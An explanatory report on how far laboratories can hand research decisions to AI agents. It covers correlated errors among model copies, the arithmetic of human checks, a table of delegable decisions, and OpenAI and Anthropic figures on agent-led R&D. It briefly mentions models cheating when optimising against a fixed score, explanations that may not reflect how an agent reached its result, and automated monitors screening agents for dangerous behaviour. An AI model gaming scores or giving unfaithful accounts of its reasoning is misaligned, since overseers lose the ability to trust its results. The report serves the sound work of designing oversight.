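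That correction may not work as well for agents. According to *The Age of AI Agents*, agents can produce more than people can review, and an agent's explanation may not reflect how it reached its result. People can't fully explain their own reasoning either, according to the paper. But scientists who keep publishing errors lose standing, while an agent has no reputation to lose. The company or laboratory behind the agent does have one, so holding it responsible could replace some of the missing pressure to avoid errors.

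Researchers also need somebody to disagree if they are to correct each other's errors. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. His colleagues were hostile for several years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years later. Bisht and colleagues think that a statistical model would probably have discarded the pattern because it contradicted the training text. But most human experts rejected it too, so the example supports including at least one investigator who thinks differently more than it supports relying on the average scientist's judgement.

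### Agreement among copies

A lab could run several copies of a model as a substitute for a scientific community and accept what they agree on. How much this helps depends on whether the copies make the same mistakes.

Suppose three reviewers answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong 0.8% of the time and all three are right 51.2% of the time, so a unanimous answer is wrong about 1.5% of the time. Now suppose half of each reviewer's errors come from a shared blind spot. A unanimous answer is then wrong about 14% of the time, which is not much better than asking one reviewer. If the reviewers are copies of the same model, adding more copies won't help with the shared errors, since every copy makes them.

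Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share many blind spots. Using models from different developers should help, but Bisht and colleagues found only a modest gain in variety. They asked 12 models from four developers to propose new hypotheses extending 50 papers on materials and 52 on biology. Each model gave ten answers per paper. On the materials papers, answers from different developers' models had an average similarity of 0.64, where 1 means practically the same meaning, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

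They also estimated how many distinct ideas a set of ten hypotheses contained. On the materials papers, the estimate rose only from 2.9 when one model wrote all ten to 3.6 when ten models wrote one each.

The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that ten scientists would have done better after reading the same paper. Bao and colleagues' comparison with scientists was inconclusive for reasoning models. Similar proposals also don't imply shared errors, since two models might suggest the same experiment and then make different mistakes in analysing it.

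Another copy of the model can still be a useful critic, as the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study were. Reviewers are probably more independent if they see the data without the first agent's reasoning, since agents that inherited a failed line of reasoning tended to fail too. New evidence is better than either kind of review, because a copy that reruns the experiment with a fresh sample can correct a mistake that every copy would have made.

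### When a human check pays

People can't check everything, so a laboratory needs some way of deciding what to check. A simple rule is that a check pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss > cost of checking

The error rate is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, the detection rate is the chance that the reviewer notices an error, and the loss is what an unnoticed error would cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of errors, and a check costs $1,000. The check is worth doing if an unnoticed error would cost $50,000, because it prevents an average loss of $3,000, but not if the error would cost $10,000, because it then prevents an average loss of only $600. The check breaks even at a loss of about $16,700.

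About 4.3% of the decisions that pass the first check are still wrong. By the same arithmetic, if each wrong decision loses $50,000, a second reviewer who independently catches 60% of them saves an average of about $1,280 per decision checked. The second check then roughly covers its cost, but it saves nothing if the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first.

Reviewers also reject good work, which the simple rule ignores. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct decisions, and each wrong rejection costs $20,000. This adds an average of $1,800 per check. When the loss is $50,000, the benefit of checking would fall from $3,000 to $1,200, so checking would still be worthwhile, but only just.

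Automated checks can be worth running even when they miss most errors. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. With that detection rate and the same 10% error rate, a review saves about $330 on average when the possible loss is $10,000, probably far more than it costs to run. The bugs in Anthropic's analysis had already passed the checks in use at the time, so the detection rate for ordinary bugs might be higher.

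The error rate is the hardest number to obtain in practice. It varies with the kind of decision, and a model's average benchmark score may be a poor guide to it. A laboratory can estimate it by having people check a random sample of decisions, including some that look safe, because checking only suspicious results would not show how often the others are wrong.

### Which decisions to hand over

Research decisions differ in how easily a laboratory can reverse them, how serious a mistake would be, and how easy it would be to detect. The table lists these differences alongside the evidence on models.

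| Decision | Reversible? | Cost of a mistake | How to check | Evidence on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code for a planned experiment | Yes | Hours of computing | Tests and reruns | Strong: sound engineering even in papers that reviewers rejected |
| Improving a method against a fixed score | Yes | Days of computing | A fresh benchmark | Strong, with occasional cheating |
| Choosing the next cheap measurement | Yes | One measurement | Comparison with a scripted strategy | Mixed: good on chemical mechanisms, worse than simple scripts in Wellocate |
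| Using up a scarce sample | No | The sample | Review of the plan beforehand | Weak: below 60% on the hardest ion-identification tasks |
| Explaining an anomaly | Usually | Weeks of misdirected work | Further experiments | Weak: GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law in one run in six |
| Abandoning a project | In principle | A missed discovery | Restarting the project | Weak: one agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours |
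| Choosing a research question | Slowly | Months or years | Almost none | Very little |

The first two kinds of decision are good ones to delegate to models. Mistakes do little harm and are usually noticed, so people can check a sample of the work and focus on whether the score measures the right thing. Letting models choose cheap measurements is also fairly safe.

When an experiment would use up a scarce sample, someone should approve the plan before the agent acts, even if the agent is usually right. The rule for checking counts a loss as avoidable only if the check comes in time to prevent it, which a check made after the sample is used up cannot do.

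When an agent abandons a project by mistake, the laboratory can return to it but has no new results that would show the error, so the agent's record looks better than it should. Continuing a project by mistake is easier to notice because the disappointing results give people a reason to stop. A laboratory could restart a few randomly chosen abandoned projects to find out how often its agent gives up too soon. Better records of failed experiments might also help models. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a program trained on unpublished failed syntheses outperformed experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce new compounds.

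The argument for keeping people in charge of choosing research questions is mostly that mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to see. It doesn't depend on people choosing questions well, which none of these comparisons measured.

### What laboratories delegate now

The two AI companies that have published the most detail describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this, OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

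More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The figure covers six months, so it partly reflects older models. It also excludes failed tasks, and agents might have succeeded without some of the interventions. Even so, the figure suggests that agents often needed help with work much shorter than the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

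By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. But the share of text is a crude measure of who makes the decisions, because deciding to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment can run to thousands of lines.

Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Full autonomy would have required it to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

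About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors screened their actions for dangerous behaviour and passed about 50 cases a week to people. That weekly count therefore doesn't measure how often a person checked whether the research was good.

Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly by finding 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asking models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and the later Claude Mythos Preview won 64%. The difference is about twice its standard error if one treats the two results as independent. Anthropic chose moments when the human had gone wrong, so the test can't show that the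 model has better judgement overall. Anthropic says people are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

All these figures come from companies reporting on themselves. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and calls its measurements preliminary. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists Anthropic's reservations, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. Surveying staff isn't a reliable alternative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to place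 outside evaluators within the company and give them access comparable to that of employees, which could let them check the numbers.
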